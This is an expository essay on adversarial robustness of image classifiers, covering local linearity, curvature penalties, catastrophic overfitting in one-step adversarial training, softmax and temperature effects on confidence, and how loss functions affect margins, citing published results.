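The gradient of these networks is far from constant, but the tangent plane may still predict the effect of the attack accurately. The integral above uses only the part of the gradient that lies along $\eta$, whereas the 250% figure compares whole gradients. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) at the image and (1, 2.5) further on. The two differ by 250% of the first one's length, but a step along the first coordinate raises the function by exactly the amount the tangent plane predicts.

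A simpler test is to compare an iterative attack with a single-step one. If the logits were linear, the extra steps would help very little. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation size of 4/255. FGSM left it with 38.0% accuracy, and twenty steps of PGD left it with 0.2%. So for more than a third of the test images, a single gradient step missed an adversarial example that existed within that limit. Some of these misses may come from FGSM's compromise between rival classes, which affects linear models too. The starting gradient was enough to fool the network on most images, so linearity explains much of the network's vulnerability here but leaves a large part unexplained.

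*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives the linear view more support. In its experiments, a linear approximation successfully predicted a model's output after random or adversarial steps away from a data point. It also proves that a network stays almost linear at an intermediate scale around the data, assuming the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. These results need not contradict the 250% figure, because a prediction of the output can be accurate even if the gradient changes a lot in directions that the step doesn't use.

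### Steep lines and gentle curves

Robust networks were mostly more linear than ordinary ones (last column of the table). If networks were fragile because they are too linear, one might expect the opposite. The DiffAI networks had about a third as many linear pieces as ordinary ones, and for a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images the ordinary networks had close to five times as many, or more. PGD training also reduced the number of pieces on CIFAR-10 but slightly increased it on MNIST.

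The puzzle disappears once slope and linearity are separated. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure departure from linearity by the largest gap between the loss and its tangent plane anywhere within the allowed perturbation:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla L(x) \right|.$$

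It follows that, for any allowed perturbation $\delta$,

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla L(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

The first term on the right is the slope's contribution and the second is the curvature's. An attack can use either. For a linear function the second term is zero, but the first can be arbitrarily large. If a function barely changes near the image, both terms must be small there or cancel each other.

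Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues work out how the two trade off when the loss is roughly quadratic near the image. Suppose the loss has to rise by $c$ before the label flips, its gradient has length $g$, and its largest curvature is $\nu$. If the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature, the shortest perturbation that flips the label has Euclidean length

$$r = \frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right).$$

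When $g = c = 1$ and there is almost no curvature, $r$ is about 1. Raising the curvature to 4 reduces $r$ to 0.5, because the loss gets steeper as the image moves. Doubling the slope with no curvature also reduces $r$ to 0.5. So curvature and a steeper slope can reduce the classifier's robustness by the same amount.

This formula assumes that the gradient is aligned with the direction of largest curvature, but in real networks the alignment is imperfect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between them was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. It rose to 0.90 after extra training on adversarial examples.

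Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that deep networks could learn a function that is flat around each training image. Such a function is very nonlinear over the whole input space, but over the distance of an attack it is linear, with a slope of zero. It is therefore reasonable to call a network "too linear" if it keeps the same large slope all the way from one class to the next, but this is not a reason to want more curvature close to the image.

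### Does making a network more linear make it more robust?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. They took normally trained networks and compared the curvature before and after a few more epochs (passes through the training data) on adversarial examples. The exact second derivative of a ReLU network's logits is zero almost everywhere, because the network is made of linear pieces. They therefore measured how much the gradient of the loss changes over a small but finite distance, which captures the bends between those pieces. Curvature fell sharply after adversarial training, and one step of FGSM became nearly as effective as twenty steps of PGD, leaving accuracy at 61.0% compared with 56.9% for PGD.

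The CURE training method was designed to test whether low curvature produces robustness or is only a side effect of it. CURE penalizes the change in the loss gradient between an image and a nearby point, in directions where the curvature tends to be high, and does not train on adversarial examples. At a perturbation size of 8/255, a ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network) trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 had 0.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 36.3% with CURE and 43.7% with standard adversarial training. CURE lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 81.2%.

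Qin and colleagues penalised $\gamma$ instead, together with the slope term from their bound. In 2019 this was among the best defences available. On ImageNet photographs with a limit of 4/255, their network kept 47.0% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and it took 7 hours to train instead of 36. At 16/255, both methods kept only around 6%. Perturbations of that size are visible, and the attack had added faint objects of other classes to some of the images.

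The "too linear" hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues is about the logits, while both penalties act on the loss, which includes the softmax. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their result as contrary to the hypothesis, but the two claims are about different functions. A model with perfectly linear logits has a curved loss, and the steeper its logits are, the more the loss curves within the reach of an attack.

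In logistic regression, the logit is exactly linear in the input, but a penalty on the nonlinearity of the loss would still push the model towards smaller weights, i.e. a smaller slope. If the model classifies an image correctly with probability 0.9, its loss is 0.105. If an attack can lower the logit by 4, the loss rises to 1.96, whereas the tangent gives only 0.51. If the weights are ten times smaller, the same attack can lower the logit by only 0.4. The loss then rises from 0.105 to only 0.153, and the tangent gives 0.145.

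Qin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For the softmax with cross-entropy,

$$|\delta^\top \nabla L(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\left(\gamma(\epsilon,x) + |e(\delta)|\right)},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. The term $e(\delta)$ is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss, built by treating the logits as linear. With $p_y = 0.9$, a $\gamma$ of 0.01 and no such error, the slope term cannot exceed 0.15. They note that no bound of this kind holds for loss functions in general.

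Their experiments fit the proof, at least on small images. On CIFAR-10 the network kept 49.38% accuracy under the strongest attack when they penalised only $\gamma$, and 51.13% when they also penalised the slope term, so penalising $\gamma$ alone produced most of the accuracy under attack. The slope term mattered more on ImageNet, where penalising it as well raised accuracy under attack from 41.3% to 47.0%.

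These results show that low curvature in the loss is associated with robustness, and that networks can be trained to have both. They don't show that linear logits by themselves make a network robust, because the penalties also restrict the slope. Both penalties would be large for a network with steep, perfectly linear logits, and that network would be fragile for the reason given in 2014.

### When one-step training collapses

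Adversarial training shows what happens when the tangent plane stops being a good approximation. Training with PGD is slow because each weight update requires a multi-step attack. Training on FGSM examples takes much less compute, and it works at first. Then, often within a single epoch, the network loses nearly all its robustness to iterative attacks while still resisting FGSM, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

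Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured "gradient alignment", the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the allowed perturbation. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image had become almost useless for predicting the gradient nearby.

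FGSM training lowers the loss at one point per image, a full step away from the image. A network can achieve this by keeping the loss low throughout the allowed region, as intended, or by curving the loss surface so that the loss peaks partway along the step and falls again by the end. In the second case, FGSM steps past the peak to a point the network classifies correctly, while an attack with smaller steps can stop at the peak.

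If this is the mechanism, shorter steps should help, because the tangent plane is more accurate over shorter distances. A popular remedy had been to start FGSM from a random point, supposedly to give the network more varied examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this also shortens the average perturbation. When training was stopped before any collapse, ordinary FGSM training reached 36.35% accuracy under PGD. The random start raised this to 45.60%, and cutting the step from 8/255 to 7/255 without randomness raised it to 45.35%. The random start failed completely by 10/255.

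They then added gradient alignment to the training objective, a method they call GradAlign. In their experiments, FGSM training no longer collapsed, even with larger perturbations, and its results came close to those of ten-step PGD training. Rocamora and colleagues later proposed ELLE (2024), a penalty that doesn't need the extra gradients. It picks two random points near the image and a third on the line between them, and penalises the difference between the loss at the third point and a linear interpolation of the losses at the other two. According to *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, ELLE reduces catastrophic overfitting even with large perturbations and long training.

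Qin and colleagues found the same divide when they varied the number of PGD steps in training. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and the networks had 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. When they trained without adversarial examples and penalized $\gamma$ directly, two steps of search gave 44.5% accuracy, but one step gave only 1.6%. Linearity penalties can therefore fail too if the search for the largest departure from linearity is too weak.

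These collapses count against the hope Goodfellow and colleagues expressed in 2014 that nonlinear effects could help models resist attack. They expected a tension between this resistance and the ease of training linear models. A collapsed network is extremely nonlinear near its images, yet PGD fools it on all of them. The nonlinearity only obstructs a one-step search, an effect called gradient masking.

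High gradient alignment doesn't guarantee robustness either. The logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s had an alignment of exactly 1, as any such model does, and still misclassified almost every FGSM example. GradAlign seems to help because it keeps FGSM accurate, so that adversarial training still uses real adversarial examples.

Recent work has focused on how the collapse starts. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, a few FGSM examples lower the loss when they should raise it. That can't happen if the loss is linear, and penalising such examples during training prevented the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the onset to gradients that become concentrated in a few input values, and replaces the FGSM step with one designed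 for such gradients. With the ordinary FGSM step, the same training recipe collapsed in one of three runs, while the other two finished nearly as robust as the new method, so the outcome can depend on the random starting point.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 updates to catch the collapse as it happened. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% and the cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. When measured at finer intervals, the two attack directions began to diverge 200 to 300 updates before robustness dropped. Local linearity is therefore lost first, as one would expect if its loss causes the failure, though the order alone doesn't prove this.

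Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. According to Pan, the weights drift into the nonlinear solution because the one-step loss does almost nothing to pull them back. An iterative attack can also miss the collapse if it is too weak. Accuracy under three-step PGD was still 86% after the collapse.

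## Can a sigmoid or softmax create an adversarial example in a trained model?

Once a network has computed the logits for an image, whether clean or attacked, only the output function remains, and it cannot change which class wins. Dividing one softmax probability by another gives

$$\frac{p_j}{p_k} = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_k}} = e^{z_j - z_k},$$

which is greater than 1 exactly when $z_j > z_k$. Ranking the classes by probability therefore gives the same order as ranking them by logit. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions this as a shortcut: a programmer who only wants the predicted class can skip the softmax. The sigmoid is just as simple. $\sigma(z) > 1/2$ means that $1 + e^{-z} < 2$, so $e^{-z} < 1$, and this holds exactly when $z > 0$.

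If a trained model's softmax is replaced with any other function that preserves the order of the logits, and the weights stay fixed, every image keeps its label, including every image an attacker could produce. The two models therefore have the same adversarial examples and the same error rate on any given set of attacked images. Removing the output function and choosing the class with the largest logit also leaves every label unchanged.

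The proof covers neither the effect of training through a softmax nor how easily an attacker can find the adversarial examples.

### Changing the confidence without changing the labels

Temperature scaling, a common example of such a replacement, divides all the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) to correct networks that were more confident than accurate. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes), it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any predicted labels. Any adversarial example that fooled the overconfident network also fools the corrected one, though probably with lower confidence.

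Some other corrections change labels. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces the logits with $Wz + b$ for a learned matrix $W$ and vector $b$, and binning, which sorts probabilities into ranges and gives each range a new value. Either can change the order of the classes, and in their experiments binning tended to change predictions and lower accuracy.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes a prediction. Their theorem also allows adding the same number to every logit, but this doesn't change the softmax output because the common factor cancels. Any other linear correction changes the label for some possible set of logits, though perhaps not one that any real image produces. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) contains another proof of essentially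 the same result.

The output function matters more if an adversarial example has to cause a *confident* mistake. Suppose we count an answer only when its probability exceeds a threshold $t$. For a sigmoid this is a threshold on the logit, $z > \log\frac{t}{1-t}$, so a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.2. For a softmax, the condition for class $k$ is

$$\sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)} < \frac{1-t}{t},$$

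which involves only the differences between logits. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the left side is 0.068 for the first class. The limit is 0.111 for $t = 0.9$ and 0.053 for $t = 0.95$, so this prediction passes the lower threshold but not the higher one.

Changing the temperature moves these limits. With $T = 2$, the sigmoid reaches 0.9 at a logit of 4.4. With several classes, a new temperature can even change which of two images has the more confident prediction. For example, with ten classes, the top class might lead a single rival by 1 for image A, with the others far behind, but lead all nine rivals by 3 for image B. The confidence is then 0.73 for A and 0.69 for B. Halving the temperature, which is equivalent to doubling all the logits, raises these to 0.88 and 0.98, so B now has the more confident prediction. The predicted labels stay the same, but if we only count mistakes above a confidence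 of 0.9, B could become adversarial without any change to the image or the weights.

### Why probability curves look abrupt

The slope of the sigmoid is

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dz} = \sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z)).$$

The sigmoid's derivative is 0.25 at $z = 0$, about 0.105 at $z = 2$ and only 0.000045 at $z = 10$. The same change in the logit can therefore have very different effects on the probability. If an attack lowers the logit by 4, from 2 to −2, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The same drop from 10 to 6 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9975.

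The attack moved both logits equally far, even though the second image's probability barely changed. Only the first image's label flipped, because that image started closer to the boundary. If the second image's logit is linear, an attack two and a half times as large will bring it to zero as well.

The same effect makes a linear change in the logit look like a sudden drop in probability. The linear model in the earlier worked example has 784 weights of size 0.05 and gives the image a logit of 5, so the worst attack of size $\epsilon$ lowers the logit to $5 - 39.2\epsilon$. The table below shows this attack on the original model and on the same model with all the weights and the constant multiplied by ten.

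| $\epsilon$ | Logit | Probability | Logit × 10 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.993 | 50.0 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 3.04 | 0.954 | 30.4 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 1.08 | 0.746 | 10.8 | 0.99998 |
| 0.15 | −0.88 | 0.293 | −8.8 | 0.00015 |
| 0.20 | −2.84 | 0.055 | −28.4 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | −4.80 | 0.008 | −48.0 | 0.000 |

Both logits fall at a constant rate and reach zero at the same $\epsilon$, about 0.13. The first probability falls gradually over most of the attack, while the second stays near 1 and then drops from 0.9 to 0.1 as $\epsilon$ grows by only 0.011. This sudden drop comes from the classifier's very nonlinear output, which affects neither where the label flips nor how fast the logit moves. Someone who saw only the last column might mistake the drop for evidence that the classifier is highly nonlinear throughout and that the attack had hit a hidden pocket. A plot of logits,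 like the one Goodfellow and colleagues published for their handwritten 4, is therefore much better evidence about local linearity than a plot of probabilities.

### When every attack shows 100% confidence

Rounding increases this flattening. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a sigmoid's output rounds to exactly 1 once its logit passes about 17. With a softmax over a thousand classes, the top class's probability always rounds to 1 if its logit leads every other by about 25 or more.

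Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, show that images with very different logits can have the same softmax confidence. They started from a photograph of an arctic fox, which a ResNet-50 classified correctly with a confidence of 0.99, and made three adversarial versions that the network labelled "radio". All three had a confidence of 1, but their largest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among the genuine photographs in the ImageNet validation set, the largest logit was about 52, and the largest for "radio" was about 23.

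The softmax confidence can also fail to reflect an attack's strength when the attack raises the logits of two wrong classes together. If two logits are 500 and 499.6 and all the others are far below, the confidence is 0.60, the same as for logits of 5 and 4.6. This would occur even with perfect arithmetic, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, although Ozbulak and colleagues describe it as another effect of limited precision.

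They also measured strength by how often adversarial examples made for one network (VGG-16) fooled another (ResNet-50). As they continued to optimise 2,000 examples, VGG-16's confidence jumped almost immediately to 100% and stayed there, while its logits and the success rate against ResNet-50 kept rising. With two target classes, the confidence stayed near 0.6 while the success rate rose. Only the valid range of pixel values limited the size of the perturbations, so some of the extra strength may come from larger changes to the image. Still, VGG-16's confidence was a poor guide to how well the attack worked on ResNet-50.

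In a follow-up paper, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) used the logits to detect such attacks. For each class, they set an upper limit on the logit based on the spread of logits among training images. With a generous limit, the method wrongly flagged at most 0.01% of genuine images on any of the datasets. A detector cannot do this using only the rounded probabilities. But the method targets attacks that continue long after the label has flipped, so an attacker can avoid detection by stopping earlier.

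Rounding can affect the label itself when a model uses a separate sigmoid for each class. Two of the outputs can both round to 1 even though their logits differ, and the label then depends on how the program breaks ties. Comparing the logits directly avoids the problem, so this is a flaw in the implementation rather than an exception to the proof.

### Confidence far from the data

The linear parts of a network and its softmax can together produce high confidence far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input $x$ by a large enough number $\alpha$ makes a ReLU network as confident as you like in one of its classes.

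The proof follows the straight line from the origin through $x$. The logits of a ReLU network have only finitely many bends along this line, so beyond the last one each logit is a fixed linear function, $z_k = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and constant for class $k$ in the region that the line has reached. Let $k$ be the class for which $v_k^\top x$ is largest. Then

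$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_l)^\top x \,+\, a_l - a_k}}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and $p_k$ approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in the same region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this assumption.

Lowering the slope of the logits only increases the $\alpha$ needed for this result, since any positive difference becomes large if $\alpha$ is large enough. Raising the temperature doesn't prevent it either, because logit differences divided by a fixed $T$ still grow without limit.

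The softmax alone doesn't cause the problem, though. Hein and colleagues also consider an RBF network with a softmax, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$ centred on the training points $x_l$. Far from all the training points, every logit is close to zero, so with $K$ classes each probability is close to $1/K$ and the confidence is near its minimum. The ReLU network has the same output function, but it becomes confident far from the training points because its logits keep moving apart.

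According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), people often overstate the scope of this theorem, which is about ReLU networks. The original proof also covers closely related piecewise linear networks, including those with leaky ReLUs or max pooling. For images, another problem is that multiplying the pixel values by a large number takes them out of the valid range.

Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform random noise by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They then moved every pixel back into the valid range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. So the procedure behind the theorem also produces high confidence on valid images, although the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling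 Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to predictions over time and reports that its models already reach their limiting behaviour a few years beyond the observed data.

### The test on Gaussian noise

Goodfellow and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2014, and varied the output layer as well as the network. They generated 10,000 noise images by drawing each of the 784 pixel values from a standard normal distribution. Noise has no correct class, so they counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 0.5. They also tested a convolutional network on 1,000 noise images of the size used in CIFAR-10.

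| Model | Data | Errors on noise | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with independent sigmoids | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Replacing the softmax with independent sigmoids reduced the errors from 98.35% to 68%. This doesn't contradict the proof that the output function cannot change a label, because the experiment measured whether a probability exceeded 0.5, not which label the model predicted. The same logits can give a probability above 0.5 with one output function and below it with another.

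Suppose one class has a logit of −1 and the other nine have −5. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits and gives the first class 0.86, which counts as an error. Sigmoids give it 0.27 and each of the others less than 0.01, so there is no error, although the same class still has the highest score. If all ten logits are 1, however, the softmax gives each class only 0.1, while the sigmoids give each class 0.73.

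The comparison also involves a different top layer, and presumably different weights, because a network trained with separate sigmoids learns to reject each class independently. The 30-point drop is good evidence that the choice of output layer affects false confidence on noise, but it doesn't separate the effect of the function itself from the effect of training with it.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the results as support for the linear explanation, because the outputs of linear models become more extreme away from the data and those of the RBF network do not. The table fits that explanation only loosely. The one model that is exactly linear before its softmax made far fewer errors than the deep maxout network with the same output function. Both models' logits can grow without limit, but the deep network's were evidently further apart on this noise. The noise is also far from anything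 in MNIST, since about half the pixel values are negative and another 16% are above 1.

Other experiments give similar figures for ordinary networks. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that an MNIST classifier had an average confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise. But the confidence depends on the kind of noise. Hein and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of only 46% on blurred noise within the valid pixel range.

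A softmax can also give low confidence on noise if the layers before it are different. In *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), an ordinary MNIST network usually had more than 90% confidence on random images. After its neurons were replaced with units that respond only within a limited region and the network was retrained, its confidence was almost always 10%, the minimum for ten classes.

### Does low confidence on noise help against adversarial examples?

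Adversarial examples lie close to real images, so a network could be uncertain about distant noise and still be confidently wrong about a slightly altered photograph. Hein and colleagues found this when they trained a CIFAR-10 network to give every class the same probability on noise images. Its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value, but it was still 98.5% on noise that an attacker had optimised for high confidence and remained at 100% on adversarial versions of real test images. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in a maxout network that they trained to make no errors on Gaussian noise. A single gradient step from a noise image could still fool it.

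Replacing the output layer with one based on distance also leaves the question open. *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (2020) compares ordinary networks with "Gauss networks", whose confidence depends on how close the features are to the centre of a class. The Gauss networks had a confidence near zero on noise, while the ordinary networks usually had more than 0.9. But when an attack on MNIST succeeded, stronger distortion made both kinds of network more confident in the wrong answer. Their confidence approached the usual level for clean test images, which was 0.98 for the ordinary networks and 0.56 for the Gauss networks.

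Hein and colleagues had more success when they trained on the optimised noise. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on adversarial versions of test images fell from 100% to 63.3%, though the network had never seen such images during training. Its error rate on clean images was also slightly lower than before. Lower confidence makes it easier to detect an attack and reject the image, but it does not restore the correct label, which still depends on the order of the logits.

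## Does training through a softmax make the logits more fragile?

Replacing the output function of a trained network doesn't change any of its labels. But during training, the softmax affects how strongly each image changes the weights. A network trained with a different output layer would have different weights, and so different logits for the same image. Several authors argue that training with the softmax and its cross-entropy loss makes the logits needlessly fragile.

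### Why the logits keep growing

With two classes, an image with a logit gap of $g$ has a cross-entropy loss of $\log(1+e^{-g})$. The loss is 0.049 for a gap of 3, 0.0025 for a gap of 6 and 0.000006 for a gap of 12, but it never reaches zero. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights, which widens all the gaps at once. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, no finite weights minimise the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the length of the weight vector then grows without limit while its direction slowly settles.

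Scaling up all the logits by the same factor doesn't move the boundary, as the earlier example of multiplying all the weights by ten showed. In a linear model, the Euclidean distance from an image $x$ to the boundary is $|w^\top x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$, which stays the same when $w$ and $b$ grow by the same factor. Scaling up the last layer of a deep network doesn't move its boundary either.

Weight decay limits this growth, but not always. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that when the penalty covers only the last layer, training can shrink that layer's weights and enlarge the features that feed into it. This lowers the penalty without changing the logits, so the loss can still approach zero.

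So if cross-entropy makes a classifier fragile, it must do so through the direction of the weights. The theory is reassuring for linear models. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, the same one a hard-margin support vector machine finds. This solution puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points.

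This happens because the loss has a flat tail. An image with gap $g$ contributes to the weight update roughly in proportion to $e^{-g}$, so an image with a gap of 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with a gap of 10. After the weights double, the gaps are 10 and 20, and the first image counts about 22,000 times as much. The images closest to the boundary eventually determine almost the whole update, which moves the boundary away from them. The process is very slow because those contributions also shrink towards zero. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why continuing to train can help long after every training image is classified correctly.

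Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial lead to the maximum-margin direction, while losses with heavier tails do not. For a linear model, the exponential tail that comes with the sigmoid or softmax is therefore an advantage, at least against attacks measured by Euclidean distance.

### How the boundary can still end up close to the data

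Nar and colleagues found an exception that comes from the constant $b$. The maximum-margin theorem covers linear models without a constant, but we can include one by appending a 1 to every input and treating $b$ as one more weight. Training then favours solutions with a small $\lVert w \rVert^2 + b^2$, whereas a support vector machine keeps only $\lVert w \rVert^2$ small. If the best boundary needs a large $b$, training can use a smaller $b$ and spread the rest over other weights.

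Suppose there are two training points, (11, 1) in one class and (9, 1) in the other. The best boundary is the vertical line where the first coordinate is 10, at a distance of 1 from each point. The weights $w = (1, 0)$ and bias $b = -10$ produce this boundary and give the points scores of 1 and −1, and the squares of the weights and bias sum to 101. Using $w = (1, -5)$ and $b = -5$ gives the same scores, but the squares sum to 51. Cross-entropy training therefore converges to the second direction, whose boundary passes within 0.196 of each point. The shortest path from either point to that boundary runs almost entirely along the second coordinate, which is the same for both points and so carries no information about the class.

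Nar and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the training points are linearly separable and all of them, in both classes, have the same value $\Delta_k$ along each of several perpendicular directions. In other words, the data lie in a flat subspace. Then the boundary's distance from the nearest training point is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the best possible distance and $B$ is the learned constant, scaled so that the closest scores from opposite classes differ by 2. In the example, $\gamma = 1$, $B = -5$ and $\Delta = 1$, which gives the same 0.196.

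They conclude that the fewer dimensions the data occupy, the more of these constant directions there are and the worse the margin is likely to be. But $B$ also depends on the $\Delta_k$ and can shrink as they grow. If both points in the example move up from height 1 to height 10, $B$ falls to about −0.1 and the distance recovers to 0.71. Subtracting the average feature vector from every point would make all the $\Delta_k$ zero and remove the extra term, with the same loss and softmax. So the weakness the theorem identifies is real, but it comes from combining cross-entropy with uncentred features and a constant that counts towards the norm.

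Nar and colleagues apply the argument to neural networks by treating the last hidden layer's outputs, called features, as the data. They prove that if this layer is linear and its weights start at zero, the features of all the training points lie on a single line through the origin. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with ReLUs to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. After training by gradient descent with momentum, the features occupied only two dimensions. With the Adam optimiser or batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs during training), the first 20 of the 84 principal components accounted for almost all the variation.

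### The remedy and what it tested

Nar and colleagues proposed *differential training*, which computes the loss on differences between points from opposite classes:

$$\sum_{i,j} \log\left(1 + e^{-w^\top (x_i - y_j)}\right).$$

Taking differences cancels the constant and any component that all the points share. For a linear classifier, this loss provably recovers the maximum-margin direction. But it is still the logistic loss with different inputs, so the proof isn't evidence that the sigmoid was at fault.

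When they applied the same loss to a neural network's features, it failed to give a large margin in the input space. A wide gap between features doesn't protect the image if the features themselves change steeply with the pixels. They then used a squared loss,

$$\left(w^\top \phi(x_i) - w^\top \phi(y_j) - 1\right)^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the feature map. This loss is lowest when the two scores differ by exactly 1, so there is no reward for enlarging the logits further. As a partial explanation of why it works better, they suggest that squared error tends to produce features with a gentler slope.

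They tested the squared version on CIFAR-10 planes and horses. Accuracy on clean test images was 94.65%, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy. PGD failed to find adversarial examples for most training and test images. Accuracy also stayed much higher under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which uses differences between logits to look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small two-class problem, and both attacks came from a standard software library. The theorem also supports a different loss from the one that did well. Nar and colleagues concede that poor margins are "not peculiar" to cross-entropy and that other well-known losses will probably produce them too.

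### Three new output layers and the attacks on them

Other groups replaced the output layer. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, used squared error with tanh outputs (tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1) and gave each class a random codeword of 128 numbers as its target. Verma and Swami used error-correcting codes made of zeros and ones. Pang and colleagues trained the features to lie near a fixed centre for each class.

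How well these designs work depends on how hard someone tries to break them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including those of Verma and Swami and of Pang and colleagues. They used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Saito and Roy's design wasn't among them, but they wrote their own attack tailored to it.

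| Design | Measure on CIFAR-10 | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, tanh, random codewords | Attacks that reach a chosen wrong class | 36.8% | 85.9% |
| Error-correcting output codes | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.031$ | 57% | under 5% |
| Fixed class centres | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.031$ | 24% | under 0.5% |

Saito and Roy tested a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. Under 40-step PGD with $\epsilon = 0.04$, the ordinary version kept 5.0% accuracy, a version with a softmax and squared error kept 70.7%, and the codeword version kept 89.7%. All three were about 93% accurate on clean images. Taken at face value, these results mean that changing the loss alone removed most of the vulnerability.

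Their other figures suggest that the attacks missed adversarial examples that existed. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a single FGSM step left the codeword model with 60.4% accuracy, while forty steps of PGD left it with 83.9%. A working iterative attack should do at least as well as one step. The untargeted C&W attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, yet it left the codeword model with about 58% accuracy. Such an attack could in principle turn the picture into a different object, so its failures can't mean that there was nothing to find.

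The tailored attack measured distances to the codewords, whereas the standard C&W attack assumes one logit per class. On MNIST, the tailored attack succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the standard attack. Saito and Roy still considered the model more robust than the ordinary model, which both attacks fooled every time.

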